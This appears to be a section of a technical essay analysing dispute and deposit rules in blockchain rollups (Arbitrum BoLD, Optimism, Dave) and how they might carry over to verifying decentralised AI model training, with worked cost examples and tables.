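BoLD went live on Arbitrum One and a smaller rollup, Arbitrum Nova, on 12 February 2025 (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'*, 2025). Arbitrum's developers recommended opening disputes to everyone on Arbitrum One only. *AIP*, the governance proposal for BoLD, gives a Security Council two days after a dispute to step in if the contracts that check the final step have a serious bug, so users still depend on the council to some extent.

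As of late 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a real attack on Arbitrum One that BoLD had to settle. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays real moves from a test network, where the money is worthless. The deposit sizes therefore rest on calculation rather than experience. Large deposits may have deterred attackers, or perhaps nobody has seriously considered an attack.

### Optimism's game and Dave

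Optimism, another large rollup, opened its dispute game on 10 June 2024, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026). As in BoLD, anyone can defend any claim and all disputes run at once. But a claim in Optimism's game commits only to a final state, not the whole history, and every move, including each step of the binary search, requires a deposit.

Nehab and colleagues say that Optimism's honest side needs at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose, which would be a resource ratio of about two. But they may mean 51% of both sides' combined money, because their 13.4% figure for BoLD matches a ratio of 6.46 only as a share of the combined total. In that case, Optimism's honest side would have to spend slightly more than the attacker.

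Nehab and colleagues designed the Dave tournament so that an honest party with little money could defeat any number of opponents. Each round of the version they recommend lasts 18 hours. In each round, the contract puts the surviving claims into groups of four and matches each claim against the others in its group. The honest side therefore never has more than three disputes at once, and it needs the same hardware however many opponents it faces.

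A claim gets a demotion each time it fails to win its group, and the contract eliminates it after 21 demotions. Nehab and colleagues chose this number so that an attacker who blocks the honest side's messages for a week in total can't eliminate the correct claim. After each round, the contract groups claims with similar numbers of demotions so that the attacker can't sacrifice half of its claims to keep the other half free of demotions.

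The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. One match costs about 0.05 ETH in fees. Against a single opponent, the honest side plays up to 21 rounds and pays at most about 3 ETH, so Nehab and colleagues set the deposit at 3 ETH. Against a million false claims, it plays 47 rounds and pays about 7 ETH, while the attacker loses 3 million ETH. They compare this with other protocols under an attack of the same size:

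| Protocol | Honest side's deposit | Honest side's other costs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
| Permissionless Refereed Tournaments, one level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels, as on Arbitrum One | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, Dave's predecessor, gives players fresh clocks in every round, so an attacker can reuse its blocking power each time. Running it on several levels makes the delay much longer. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that four false claims at each of three levels could keep it going for 27 weeks.

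Nehab and colleagues see what the attacker can win as the important difference between Dave and BoLD. If the attacker outspends the honest side in BoLD, a false claim succeeds and the attacker may be able to take everything on the rollup. In Dave, they argue, more money buys only a little more delay. They say disputes will take two to five weeks in practice, but by their own estimates a dispute could take about seven weeks if an attacker posts a million claims and also uses its full week of blocking.

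### What a delay costs

Shoup argues in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that Dave makes delay far too cheap. He co-wrote BoLD, while Nehab and colleagues work on the rival Cartesi protocols, so each side is defending its own design.

Shoup uses a faster variant of Dave with 10-hour rounds. Without blocking any messages, an attacker can make a dispute last 8.75 days (21 rounds) with one false claim and 12 days with eight. Users have to wait a week anyway, so one false claim adds 1.75 days. With the main design's 18-hour rounds, one false claim could make the dispute last 15.75 days. BoLD with one level adds only a few hours unless the attacker blocks messages.

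In Dave, the 1.75 days cost the attacker a deposit of 3 ETH. Shoup thinks the deposit should at least equal the harm to users who are waiting for their money, and first estimates that harm for a run on the rollup. In April 2025, Arbitrum One held about a million ETH. At 5% a year, a delay of 1.75 days would cost its owners

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 1.75 ÷ 365 = 240 ETH

A commenter asked whether a smaller deposit would be enough on an ordinary day. Shoup then estimated the harm from delay using the actual withdrawal rate, about 270 ETH an hour, and got only 1.4 ETH, less than Dave's deposit. But single withdrawals of 100,000 ETH also occur, and an attacker who timed a claim to delay one would cause about 24 ETH of harm. Shoup still prefers a deposit well above 3 ETH because some of the costs of delay are hard to measure, but he admits this is "murky territory".

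The commenter replied that an attacker gains little from causing a delay, so it's unclear how far a designer should go to prevent the worst case. That seems a fair objection to the 240 ETH figure, but it doesn't justify the 3 ETH deposit, because an attacker can see large withdrawals coming and time its attack to coincide with them.

### The square-root rule

Shoup also objects to judging BoLD by its three-level version. Dave avoids levels by having the winner prove the disputed step cryptographically, and BoLD could do the same. Shoup derives a simple rule for the deposit in a one-level protocol.

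Let *T* be the attacker's total budget, *B* the deposit for each claim, and *P* the honest side's cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can post at most *T*/*B* false claims. The honest side needs enough money to defeat them all and to make one deposit of its own, so its budget *C* is at most

*C* = (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*

A small deposit lets the attacker post many claims, which makes the first term large. A large deposit makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal:

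*TP*/*B* = *B*, and therefore *B* = √(*TP*)

Putting this back into the formula gives

*C* = 2√(*TP*)

If the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, the honest side's budget needs to grow only tenfold, provided the designer adjusts the deposit. For an attacker with 3 million ETH and a cost of 1.3 ETH per false claim, Shoup calculates a deposit of about 2,000 ETH and a defence budget of about 4,000 ETH. Separate one-on-one matches would avoid much of the expensive storage on Ethereum and cut the cost per claim to 0.08 ETH, which would lower the deposit to about 500 ETH and the defence budget to about 1,000 ETH. Both defence budgets are far below the 465,000 ETH that three-level BoLD would need and far above Dave's 10 ETH.

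In the illustrative job, with a dispute cost of $600 and an attacker with $1 million, the rule gives

*B* = √($1,000,000 × $600) ≈ $24,500

*C* = 2 × $24,500 ≈ $49,000

The attacker can afford 40 false results. The honest trainer needs $24,000 to refute them and $24,500 for its own deposit. It gets all of this back if it wins and the network reimburses its costs, but it first has to raise about $49,000 for a job on which it makes $2,000.

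The attacker spends about 20 times as much as the honest trainer. Alvarez and colleagues leave out the trainer's own deposit, which raises the ratio to about 41, so an assessor comparing two protocols has to check whether each one counts that deposit.

Nobody knows an attacker's budget exactly, but a moderate error in estimating it adds little to the defence budget. A deposit of half or double the best size raises the defence budget by only 25%. If the attacker turns out to have $4 million and the deposit is still $24,500, the honest trainer needs about $122,000, compared with $98,000 under the best deposit against a $4 million attacker.

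The rule protects only against exhaustion, so a network should set the deposit at the highest amount that any of its purposes requires. The $24,500 deposit happens to be close to the $24,000 used earlier to discourage collusion, but deterring a trainer who can earn $100,000 from a backdoor and faces checks on only four of the 20 intervals takes $388,000. With a $388,000 deposit, the attacker trying to outspend honest parties could afford only two false results, and refuting both would cost $1,200.

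Even an honest trainer with enough money may also lose if all the disputes run at once. If the 40 fakes go wrong in different parts of the run, the honest trainer has to rerun about 16,800 steps, more than twice the original job. One set of machines probably couldn't finish in time, so the trainer would have to rent more at short notice. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that BoLD needs honest parties who can obtain computing power in proportion to the number of attackers. This costs little on Arbitrum One, since Arbitrum estimates that the heaviest part of a dispute takes about $2.50 of rented computing.

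### Deposits that rise during an attack

A fixed deposit of $24,500 is wasteful when nobody is attacking. Shoup discusses a variant, also from the BoLD paper, in which the first claim takes a deposit of *P*, the second 2*P*, the third 3*P* and so on. Posting *N* claims then costs the attacker about

*P* + 2*P* + … + *NP* ≈ *N*²*P*/2

so an attacker with budget *T* can post about √(2*T*/*P*) of them. In the worst case, the honest side posts its claim last. It then pays a deposit of about *NP* and another *NP* to defeat the false claims, which makes

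*C* = 2*NP* = 2√(2*TP*)

This is about 41% more than under the fixed rule, but the designer no longer has to guess the attacker's budget, and the deposit stays very small in normal times. For the illustrative job, the first deposit would be $600. An attacker with $1 million could post 57 false results, and an honest trainer who came last would then need about $69,000, including a deposit of $34,800. Because deposits rise, an honest trainer is better off posting early.

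Shoup also suggests capping the cost of defence. Once an attacker has posted about ten false claims, proving the rollup's whole result cryptographically is cheaper than continuing to dispute them. He estimates that such a proof costs at most 0.8 ETH, so a deposit of 0.16 ETH would be enough and no attack could cost the honest side more than 1.8 ETH. A reply to his post says that the rollup BOB already uses a similar design, Kailua. A training network can't copy this yet, because proving the illustrative job would cost about $1.4 million even at the lowest overhead measured so far.

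In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025), the honest side pays for later disputes with its winnings from earlier ones. It fights a few opponents in the first round, receives a reward from each loser's deposit, and uses the money to fight about twice as many in the next, so it can start with the same capital however many opponents there are. With one dispute in the first round, the honest trainer could defeat 40 fakes in six rounds (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 9), as long as each win paid for two more disputes. The network would have to pay out each reward before the next round starts, and the client would have to wait for all six rounds.

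### Bribing the block producers

An attacker that can stop the defender's messages from reaching the contract may not need to outspend the defender on disputes. On Ethereum, a different validator chooses the transactions for each block, and the attacker can offer that validator more money to leave out a message than the defender offers to include it.

Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, model this as a series of auctions. The defender has a budget *D* and has to get *n* messages into any of the *t* blocks in the challenge period. In each block it makes an offer, the attacker sees the offer and can match it, and only the winner pays. The attacker, with a budget *A*, can be certain of winning if and only if

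*A* ≥ *D* × (*t* − *n* + 1)/*n*

The defender's best plan is to offer *D*/*n* in every block. The defender needs to win only *n* blocks, while the attacker has to win all but *n* − 1 of the blocks in the challenge period and pay at least *D*/*n* for each. A long challenge period therefore gives the defender a large advantage.

For BoLD, Berger and colleagues assume about 50,000 blocks in a week, up to 60 messages, and an attacker who would spend $10 billion because it could steal that much. The defender then needs about $12 million. They estimate that about 2% of block producers use standard software that takes the transactions with the highest fees. To keep a message out of one of those blocks, the attacker has to fill nearly the whole block, at about 60 times the defender's cost. This reduces the budget the defender needs to about $5.6 million. If around 20 block producers could each put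 the message into every block, as under a proposal for Ethereum, the budget would fall below $1 million.

In the illustrative job, a trainer sends about six messages in a dispute. Against an attacker with $1 million, ignoring the time needed for recomputation, it would need the following budget for transaction fees:

| Challenge period | Blocks | Trainer's budget |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50,000 | $120 |
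| One day | 7,200 | $834 |
| One hour | 300 | $20,339 |

A network that wants results quickly could therefore shorten the period to a day without much risk from bribery, but not to an hour. A week also protects against an attacker who controls enough of Ethereum to decide which blocks count, a case this model doesn't cover. Berger and colleagues leave for later work the case where the attacker starts several disputes at once to increase the number of messages.

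### Pooling the deposit

Nehab and colleagues object that large deposits shut out independent participants. Few people can lock up 3,600 ETH, so in practice only the rich may be able to dispute a claim, even if the rules allow anyone to.

In Arbitrum, small participants can pool their money for a deposit. Somebody creates a contract that names the claim they believe is correct. Others check the claim with their own copy of the software and add money, and once the contract holds enough, anyone can trigger it to post the claim. If the claim wins, the contributors take their money back. They don't have to trust each other, because the contract can use the money only for that claim. Arbitrum also points out that anybody can watch for false claims without a deposit, and that the rollup needs only one honest party to post claims.

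Pooling is a reasonable answer if the pool fills in time. Contributors have about 6.4 days to raise the first deposit, and they may need far more money for the lower levels if the attacker posts many claims. The attacker can spend months preparing and then start when honest participants are short of money. Arbitrum's software has an option to create and join pools automatically, but according to its documentation, the option is not available yet.

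Arbitrum's developers also accept that pools don't solve the problem for a small rollup. They recommended that Arbitrum Nova keep its approved list because Nova held only about $46 million, compared with $17 billion on Arbitrum One. A deposit of 3,600 ETH would have been about a fifth of Nova's funds, and few users would have had enough at stake to help raise it. A smaller deposit would have made delay attacks cheap.

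Honest trainers could pool their money too. Ten of them could raise the $49,000 for the illustrative job by putting in $4,900 each. But a contributor, like any other outsider, would have to spend $10,000 to check that the pool was backing the correct result.

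## Dividing a cheater's deposit

An outsider who spends $10,000 to discover that a training result is fake will want that money back, and the obvious source is the cheater's deposit. According to *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025), most rollups promise nearly all of a confiscated deposit to whoever wins the dispute. A cheater can exploit this by also acting as the challenger, winning the dispute and recovering most of its own deposit.

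### Cheaters who challenge themselves

Suppose a training network lets anyone challenge a result and pays the winner half of the cheater's $24,000 deposit. A trainer submits a fake result. An honest challenger spends $10,000 rerunning the job, finds the fraud and opens a dispute. The trainer then challenges its own result from a second account. It answers the honest challenger as slowly as the rules allow and loses to its own account as quickly as possible. The second account wins first and collects $12,000, and the honest challenger gets nothing.

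If *α* is the share of the deposit that goes to the winner, Lee puts the cheater's loss at

(1 − *α*) × deposit

At *α* = 1, the cheater loses only its fee for the job and some transaction costs, so deterring it takes more audits. With the full $24,000 deposit at risk, auditing 25% of results is enough to make faking the illustrative job unprofitable. If the cheater can recover half of the deposit, the audit rate has to be 37.5%, and if it can recover all of it, 75%.

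A client who hires two trainers and admits no outsiders avoids this problem too, because the honest trainer always collects.

The rollup Optimism shows how self-challenging can work in a real protocol. Deposits for moves in its dispute game range from 0.08 ETH at the top level to 60 ETH at the deepest. Once the game is final, the contract normally pays the deposit on each defeated claim to the party that countered it. If several accounts counter the same claim, the deposit goes only to the one whose counterclaim is furthest left, meaning earliest in the disputed computation. Taiwo (2024), in *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System*, explains that honest players need a reason to take part as well as to be honest.

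Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* describes how a player called Bob can use that rule. Bob makes a bad claim, and Alice counters it correctly. Bob then counters his own claim from a position further left than Alice's. His counter is wrong too, but if nobody answers it, he gets his deposit back and Alice gets nothing, even though the game still reaches the correct result. To stop him, Alice has to make another move and put down another deposit.

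### Selling the victory

A cheater without a second account can sell the right to win. In a scheme Lee describes, the cheater sets up an auction contract and puts in a sum equal to the reward. Challengers who have opened disputes bid for the right to finish first. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which the cheater receives once the winner's dispute finishes first. If the cheater breaks its promise, the auction winner gets the money the cheater put in.

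Challengers value the reward almost equally, so they bid nearly all of it. Let *R* be the reward and suppose that each of *n* bidders values winning at a random amount between *R* − *μ* and *R*. The second-highest bid is then *R* − 2*μ*/(*n* + 1) on average, which makes the cheater's expected loss

(1 − *α*) × deposit + 2*μ*/(*n* + 1)

Suppose the winner of a dispute gets the whole $24,000 and valuations vary by $1,000. With three bidders, the cheater recovers $23,500 on average and loses $500. With nine, it loses $200. More bidders and a larger reward both reduce the cheater's loss, contrary to what the network's designer would expect.

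The number of bidders probably stays small, though, because each bidder wins only one auction in *n*, which makes the average gain per bidder *μ*/(*n*(*n* + 1)). Lee instead assumes that challengers join whenever the auction winner's average gain, *μ*/(*n* + 1), exceeds the cost of taking part. The average gain per bidder is $83 with three bidders and $50 with four, so if opening a dispute costs $74 in blockchain fees, the fourth challenger would lose money on average by joining. None of the challengers recovers the $10,000 spent on finding the fraud.

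### Delaying the reward or hiding the challenge

One of Lee's two remedies is to put the reward in escrow. The contract locks the money when the first valid challenge arrives and pays it only after the dispute period ends, so a challenger gains nothing by finishing first. The contract then needs another rule for choosing the winner, which Lee does not specify.

If the protocol pays the earliest challenger, a cheater can prepare a challenge against itself and watch for transactions waiting to enter a block. When an honest challenge appears, the cheater pays the block producer to place the prepared challenge first. Honest challengers could avoid this by sending their transactions to block producers privately.

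The other remedy applies commit-then-reveal to the decision to challenge. All challengers commit to challenging or not challenging before anyone reveals a choice. The cheater therefore has to decide whether to challenge itself before it knows whether anyone else has found the fraud. If nobody has, its own challenge would expose a fraud that might have succeeded.

Lee's version sets no penalty for failing to reveal, so a cheater could commit to a challenge every time and reveal it only after somebody else did. Checkers who fail to reveal must therefore lose a deposit, as must trainers who fail to reveal their results. The network should also ask all its checkers to commit in every period, because a lone commitment would suggest that something is wrong. Lee proposes combining this with regular attention tests, though the combination would require more blockchain transactions.

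Commitments also don't stop challengers from cooperating with the cheater. Mouallem and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, point out that a participant can open its commitment early to prove its decision to someone offering bribes. Their solution uses trusted hardware that prevents early disclosure, but the network then depends on the hardware's maker.

### Two goals for a reward rule

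Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask whether any division of the deposit can both repay honest challengers and punish the cheater. They set two goals:

1. When there is fraud, no honest challenger loses money on average by taking part.
2. When challengers expose the fraud, the cheater and its accomplices together lose at least a fraction *η* of the deposit.

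The network pays a share *α* of the deposit to successful challengers and burns (destroys) the rest. Some challengers collude with the cheater and submit valid challenges to recover part of the deposit.

If the reward goes to a single winner, everything depends on how the network chooses that winner. Lee and colleagues consider three ways:

- **The cheater sells first place.** Its own accounts can outbid everyone, because they are paying themselves. Honest challengers never win and always lose what they spent on finding the fraud. Changing the deposit or the winner's share makes no difference.
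- **Block producers sell first place.** Competing challengers bid away nearly the whole reward, so the winner can't recover the cost of finding the fraud. This result depends on strong competition. A challenger with no serious rival could still make a profit.
- **The network draws the winner at random.** With *N* challengers, each wins one time in *N*, so the reward has to cover the cost of all *N* checks.

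A random draw can meet the first goal if the deposit is large enough. Suppose ten challengers each spend $10,000 rerunning the illustrative job, and a dispute costs the winner up to $1,000 more. The reward must then be at least 10 × $10,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Each additional challenger raises this minimum by $10,000, so with enough challengers, no affordable deposit can cover it.

### Paying every valid challenger

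The alternative is to divide the reward equally among all challengers who prove the fraud. The order in which they prove it then doesn't matter, so the cheater can't sell a place in that order and has no reason to finish one dispute before another.

Suppose three of the ten challengers collude with the cheater, each challenger's total cost is $11,000, and the network wants the cheater's side to lose at least 80% of the deposit (*η* = 0.8). A deposit of $165,000 meets both goals if the network pays out two thirds and burns one third:

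- The ten challengers share $110,000. Each gets $11,000, so the honest ones break even.
- The three colluders return $33,000 to the cheater's side, which therefore loses $132,000, exactly 80% of the deposit.
- The network burns the remaining $55,000.

These figures leave out what the colluders spend on their own challenges. A smaller deposit can't work. Each challenger has to receive at least $11,000, so the colluders always recover at least $33,000, and that must not exceed 20% of the deposit. For *A* colluders and a cost of *c* per challenger, the condition is

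deposit ≥ *cA*/(1 − *η*)

which here is $33,000/0.2, or $165,000. The total number of challengers doesn't appear in this formula, and Lee and colleagues call the result scale-free. But the network also can't pay out more than the deposit, so the deposit must be at least *cN* as well. The first condition is the stricter one only while

*A*/*N* > 1 − *η*

With *η* at 0.8, that means while more than 20% of challengers collude. The next table keeps the number of colluders at three and adds honest challengers:

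| Challengers | Share colluding | Minimum because of colluders | Minimum to repay everyone | Deposit needed | Share paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | $165,000 | $110,000 | $165,000 | 67% |
| 12 | 25% | $165,000 | $132,000 | $165,000 | 80% |
| 15 | 20% | $165,000 | $165,000 | $165,000 | 100% |
| 20 | 15% | $165,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 | 100% |
| 40 | 7.5% | $165,000 | $440,000 | $440,000 | 100% |

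With up to 15 challengers, the network can repay each added challenger with money it would otherwise have burned. Beyond 15, none of that money is left, and each added challenger raises the deposit by $11,000.

With ten challengers, paying everybody takes a slightly larger reward than a random draw ($110,000 instead of $101,000), because all of them go through a dispute, but it makes the punishment certain. If the network drew a single winner for the same $110,000, a colluder would win three times in ten, and the cheater's side would then lose only $55,000. The loss would still average 80% of the deposit, but a cheater willing to gamble might find the draw attractive.

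### Limits of the result

Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the challengers collude. That is hard to ensure where accounts are easy to create. If the cheater's side in the example added ten more accounts, it would control 13 of the 20. The share per account would fall from $11,000 to $5,500, so each honest challenger would receive half as much, and the cheater's side would lose 57% of its deposit instead of 80%.

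Honest challengers have a reason to multiply their accounts too. One run of the job is enough to support any number of challenges, and with equal shares, two accounts earn twice as much as one. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, analyse this for payments to parties that routinely check a rollup. If the total payment doesn't fall as accounts are added, having one account per operator is stable only if the number of operators is at most

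1 + 2*d*/*c*

where *c* is the cost of running the computation and *d* the cost of each extra account. On Arbitrum One, they find room for only two operators at the default settings.

The same reasoning should apply to a shared reward for finding fraud. If a rerun costs $10,000 and an extra account costs $600 in dispute expenses, the formula gives 1.12, so the reward would sustain only one independent challenger. It would sustain ten only if each extra account cost $45,000. Anchuri and colleagues show that a total payment that shrinks once claims pass a target number can support many more operators, up to 30 on Arbitrum One. But a shrinking reward would leave honest challengers with a loss if unexpectedly many of them exposed the same fraud, and this conflicts with the first goal.

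The model has a single stage, whereas disputes in BoLD and Dave have several rounds, and a cheater can try to capture a reward in each. Lee and colleagues expect the same problems at every stage but haven't proved it. Their model also doesn't limit the number of winners, while an actual contract can process only a limited number of challenges before its deadline. If places were scarce, challengers would bid for them again.

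Equal shares are a simplification too. A network could pay early challengers more, to discourage latecomers from copying their work, but a cheater who had prepared its own challenge in advance would benefit most. A similar worry applies to newer rollups that settle a dispute with one cryptographic proof. The cheater knows about the fraud first, so it can start computing the proof before it posts the false result.

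For training, the most serious limitation is that the first goal covers only fraudulent jobs. If one job in a hundred is fraudulent, a challenger that checks them all spends about $1 million for every $11,000 it receives, so the reward would have to be about 90 times larger. If the network pays for routine checks separately, the reward only has to cover the dispute. At $600 per challenger, the minimum deposit in the example then falls from $165,000 to $9,000, although deterring fraud may require a much larger one.

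A designer could accept weaker goals. One is to require only that at least one honest challenger breaks even, but the network's safety then depends on who takes part and what fees they face. Another is to punish cheaters only lightly, as long as somebody catches them. Lee and colleagues object that cheap failed attacks can still cause congestion and delay. In training, light penalties would also let a cheater keep trying until it found a job that nobody had checked.

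### Burning, refunding and rewarding

The same $165,000 deposit produces very different results depending on how the network divides it. In this table there are again ten challengers, three of whom collude:

| Use of the deposit | Each honest challenger's result | Loss to the cheater's side |
|---|---|---|
| Burn everything | −$11,000 | $165,000 (100%) |
| Refund dispute costs of $1,000 each, burn the rest | −$10,000 | $162,000 (98%) |
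| Divide two thirds among challengers, burn the rest | $0 | $132,000 (80%) |
| Divide everything among challengers | +$5,500 | $115,500 (70%) |
| Pay everything to one winner, who is a colluder | −$10,000 | $0 |

Burning a cheater's deposit guarantees the punishment, because the cheater cannot recover the burned money through other accounts. However, burning does not compensate the people who find the fraud. A refund makes it affordable to defend a correct result, but only a reward pays people to look for fraud. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that few protocols currently burn any of the deposit.

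A network can also send the confiscated money to its treasury and spend it later. This punishes the cheater almost as surely as burning the money would, provided the cheater has little influence over the treasury.

Burning penalties can make bribery cheaper when the network fines checkers for staying silent. Mouallem and colleagues study *n* checkers who each pay a penalty *λ* if they fail to report a problem that another checker reports. If the contract burns these penalties and pays a fixed reward *r* for reporting, an attacker can silence all the checkers for *n*(*r* + *λ*). If the penalties instead go to the checkers who reported, a checker who reports alone collects from all the others, and the cost of silencing everyone rises to *λn*(*n* − 1). For ten checkers, with *r* and *λ* both at $10,000, that is $900,000 instead of $200,000. The checkers must be independent, however, because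 an attacker who owned eight of the ten would only have to bribe the other two.

### Arbitrum's small bounty

Arbitrum refunds honest parties almost in full but rewards them very little. Its contracts confiscate the deposits behind false claims and send them to a treasury controlled by the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation through which Arbitrum's token holders vote. People who defended the correct claim with deposits in the lower levels of a dispute are eligible for a "defender's bounty" of 1%, in proportion to their deposits.

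An attacker that backs one false claim at all three levels of BoLD forfeits 4,234 ETH. A 1% bounty on that amount is about 42 ETH, so an attacker that collected the whole bounty through another account would still lose 99% of its deposits. The governance proposal *AIP* is ambiguous about the amount of the bounty. One sentence applies the 1% to all confiscated funds, while another applies it only to those from the lower-level deposits, which would make the bounty about 6 ETH.

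Arbitrum keeps the bounty small mainly because an attacker can sometimes profit by placing the honest deposits itself. A large reward might also make honest parties waste money racing to make the same move. Finally, BoLD determines which top-level claim is correct without classifying every move below it as honest or dishonest, so the contract has no simple list of people to reward.

According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, the lower-level disputes continue after the correct claim has won, so that defenders can prove which deposits supported it. The contract then returns those deposits automatically. It may also return an attacker's deposit from a side dispute in which no honest party took part. The Foundation considers this harmless because the attacker only breaks even, but warns that it would be harmful if such deposits earned a reward. The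 1% bounty is such a reward, so somebody has to exclude irrelevant disputes by hand. The Foundation can do this when it calculates the bounty outside the blockchain, and the DAO can do it when it votes on whether to approve the payment.

The Arbitrum Foundation also refunds transaction fees by hand. It replays the dispute and checks whether an honest player would have made each move at that point, according to its *Reimbursing honest party gas costs in Arbitrum BoLD*. If two people made the same move, only the first gets a refund, because otherwise anybody could copy honest moves to drain the fund. The Foundation intends to limit the fee rate it will refund, to stop people from overpaying on purpose. An update to *AIP* caps total refunds at the amount confiscated.

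Arbitrum doesn't reimburse computing costs, which are only a few dollars per dispute on a rollup. In the illustrative training dispute, the same policy would refund the honest trainer's $74 in blockchain fees but not the $526 spent on recomputation.

Posting claims when there is no dispute also costs money, because 3,600 ETH locked in a deposit earns no interest. Arbitrum offers a service fee to the active proposer, the party whose deposit backs the latest correct claim. The fee follows what Ethereum validators earn, about 3% to 4% a year. Only one proposer can be active at a time, so the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* puts the maximum cost at 108 ETH a year, assuming a 3% rate. The Foundation's own proposer uses the DAO's money and receives neither this fee nor the bounty.

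Anyone who wants the bounty, the service fee or a refund of transaction fees must pass the Foundation's identity checks. Arbitrum gives legal reasons, such as compliance with sanctions. The checks should also make it harder for an attacker to collect a bounty on its own false claim, though the attacker could still send someone else to collect. An anonymous defender gets its deposits back from the contract but must pay its own transaction fees.

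In *AIP BOLD Security Analysis*, red-swan and michael-oz of the security company OpenZeppelin thought Arbitrum might be able to pay defenders more. They suggested paying a larger share when a dispute had caused little delay, since an attacker who disputes with itself does no harm if it delays nobody. They also suggested postponing rewards by six months and letting the DAO cancel them if it saw a sustained attack. An attacker would then have to finance each new attack without the proceeds of the last. The first suggestion suits a rollup, where delay is the main damage from a false claim that fails. It suits training less well, because a cheater who gets its deposit back after a failed fraud can afford to try again on the next job.

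The reviewers also asked the DAO to keep monitoring how many honest parties remain, since the last one would have nobody to challenge it. Unlike a rollup's users, outsiders to a fine-tuning job have no money at stake, and a bounty of 1% of a $165,000 deposit would pay them $1,650, far less than the cost of a rerun. It would also do little to break up collusion, because a trainer in the illustrative job gives up $9,000 by betraying its partner. A 1% bounty would exceed that amount only if the deposit were more than $900,000.

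## Applying rollup rules to training networks

Arun and colleagues name BoLD as a possible template for the incentives that Verde lacks. BoLD is a set of rules for running a dispute, and it assumes that at least one honest party will take part. Most of the rules would work for training, but the assumption is harder to satisfy because checking a training job is expensive and outsiders have nothing at stake.

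| | Optimistic rollup | Illustrative training job | Does the rollup's rule carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Public, on the parent chain | Held by the client, often private | Only if the client publishes the data |
| Cost of checking a result | Cents | $10,000 | No, somebody has to pay the checkers |
| Who loses from a wrong result | Everyone with money on the rollup | The client and the model's users | No, outsiders have no reason to check |
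| Value at risk | Visible on the blockchain | The fee plus the unknown value of a backdoor | Partly, but the deposit depends on a guess |
| Harm from delay | Everybody's withdrawals wait | One client and its trainers wait | Yes, with smaller deposits |
| Saved state | Every checker already has it | About 96 GB for full training of an 8-billion-parameter model | Yes, if somebody stores and shares it |
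| Final step of a dispute | A contract checks one instruction | The referee reruns a floating-point operator | Only if the parties split the operator further |

### Inputs, motives and deposits

On a rollup, the starting state and the list of transactions are on the parent chain before anyone posts a result, so anybody can work out the correct answer. A training client can imitate this by publishing a hash of its dataset before the job starts, but the hash doesn't give anybody the data. If a challenger complains that the client won't send the files, a contract can't verify whether the client is withholding them or the challenger is lying. Public storage solves this for public datasets, but disputes over confidential ones have to stay among the trainers the client hired.

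Paying honest parties is a bigger obstacle. Alvarez and colleagues point out in a footnote that when nobody disputes a correct claim, there are no confiscated deposits to share, so honest parties need another source of money to cover their costs. Those costs are minimal on a rollup, but in training the client would have to cover them, at $10,000 for each check.

A rollup can also reuse deposits because each claim builds on the last. On Arbitrum One, one active proposer's 3,600 ETH can back successive claims. Training jobs are separate, so each needs its own deposits. For illustration, a network running 1,000 jobs at once, with two trainers per job each depositing $24,000, would tie up $48 million to secure jobs that pay $24 million in fees.

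Training is easier than rollups only with respect to delay. Arbitrum began its deposit calculation with the $3.27 million that a week's delay could cost its users. In the illustrative job, a week's delay holds up $72,000 in fees and deposits, costing the trainers $69 in interest at 5% a year. The client may lose much more if it needs the model urgently, but it can put a price on that loss itself. A training network should therefore base its deposits on the gain from fraud and treat delay as a minor consideration.

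### How long an outsider needs

Alvarez and colleagues give a simple rule for the length of the challenge period in Arbitrum's first protocol. It must be at least

*C*ₘₐₓ + *D*

where *C*ₘₐₓ is the longest total time for which an attacker could block the honest party's messages, and *D* is the time the honest party needs for its moves if nobody blocks them. They put *C*ₘₐₓ at about a week and *D* at several hours.

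In training, *D* depends on who is defending. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the illustrative job takes 4,000 GPU-hours. A hired trainer already has its checkpoints and reruns only 421 steps, which takes about three hours on 64 GPUs. An outsider who waits for a result before checking it has to run the whole job first. If dividing the work among more GPUs wastes no time, the minimum challenge periods are:

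| GPUs | If only hired trainers can dispute | If outsiders can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.1 days | 9.7 days |
| 8 | 8.1 days | 28.9 days |

A network that sets the period at ten days is therefore open only to outsiders with a lot of hardware. The network could let outsiders start at the same time as the hired trainers, but then they would spend $10,000 before there was any result to dispute.

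### Taking over a correct claim

Outsiders might still be useful for the narrower task of rescuing a correct result that its author doesn't defend. The author's machines may have failed, or the author may have posted the result intending to lose. BoLD's history commitments allow a rescue because, according to Alvarez and colleagues, the commitments leave only one justifiable answer at each point in the search, so it doesn't matter who gives it.

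In Verde's original design, a trainer first commits to 20 checkpoints and reveals finer lists of hashes only when a dispute reaches them. A saboteur could post the correct 20 checkpoints and then give false hashes for the steps between them. To prevent this, the network would need a rule like the one in BoLD's three-level version, which lets anyone put down a deposit and post a rival history of the disputed steps.

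The production design that Gensyn describes is closer to BoLD with a single level. For every training step, each provider builds a Merkle tree of the inputs, operator and output of each operation. It then combines these trees into one tree for the whole run, which commits it to all 8,000 steps at once. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this brings back the 33 hours of hashing that Verde's checkpoints were meant to avoid, and the output of every operation must be hashed too. A provider can hash while it trains, but it needs extra processors to do so.

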